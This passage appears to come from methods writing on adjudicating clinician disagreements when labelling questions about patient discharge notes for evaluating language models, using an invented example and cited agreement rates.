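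For the matched comparison, the adjudicators should review every question on which the clinicians disagreed and every one where the model confidently contradicted them. They should also review a random sample of the rest, since clinicians and models can make the same mistake. They shouldn't see which verdict came from the model.

In the invented example, they would find several causes. The clinician who said that the note gives the patient's white cell count for the day she went home had probably missed the words "on arrival". A model shouldn't become less confident because of that mistake. Those who said yes to the metformin question had added a diagnosis that the note doesn't give. The instructions already forbid that, so the label stays "unanswerable".

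The length of stay is different because "went home on day 4" could mean three days or four, depending on how one counts. Asking "On which day did she go home?" would remove the ambiguity. *VeriFact* found that narrower wording can help. Clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims from text written by a language model, but on 66.6% of whole sentences written by people. Some of that gap may be due to who wrote the text.

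The rule does not settle the ceftriaxone question. The note records pneumonia and an antibiotic, but not that the antibiotic was given for the pneumonia. The adjudicators would have to decide whether a reader may infer this, add the decision to the instructions and ask the clinicians to vote again. If the clinicians still split six to four, the question should stay in the results as disputed, with its original votes, and a model confidence of 0.98 would be too high.
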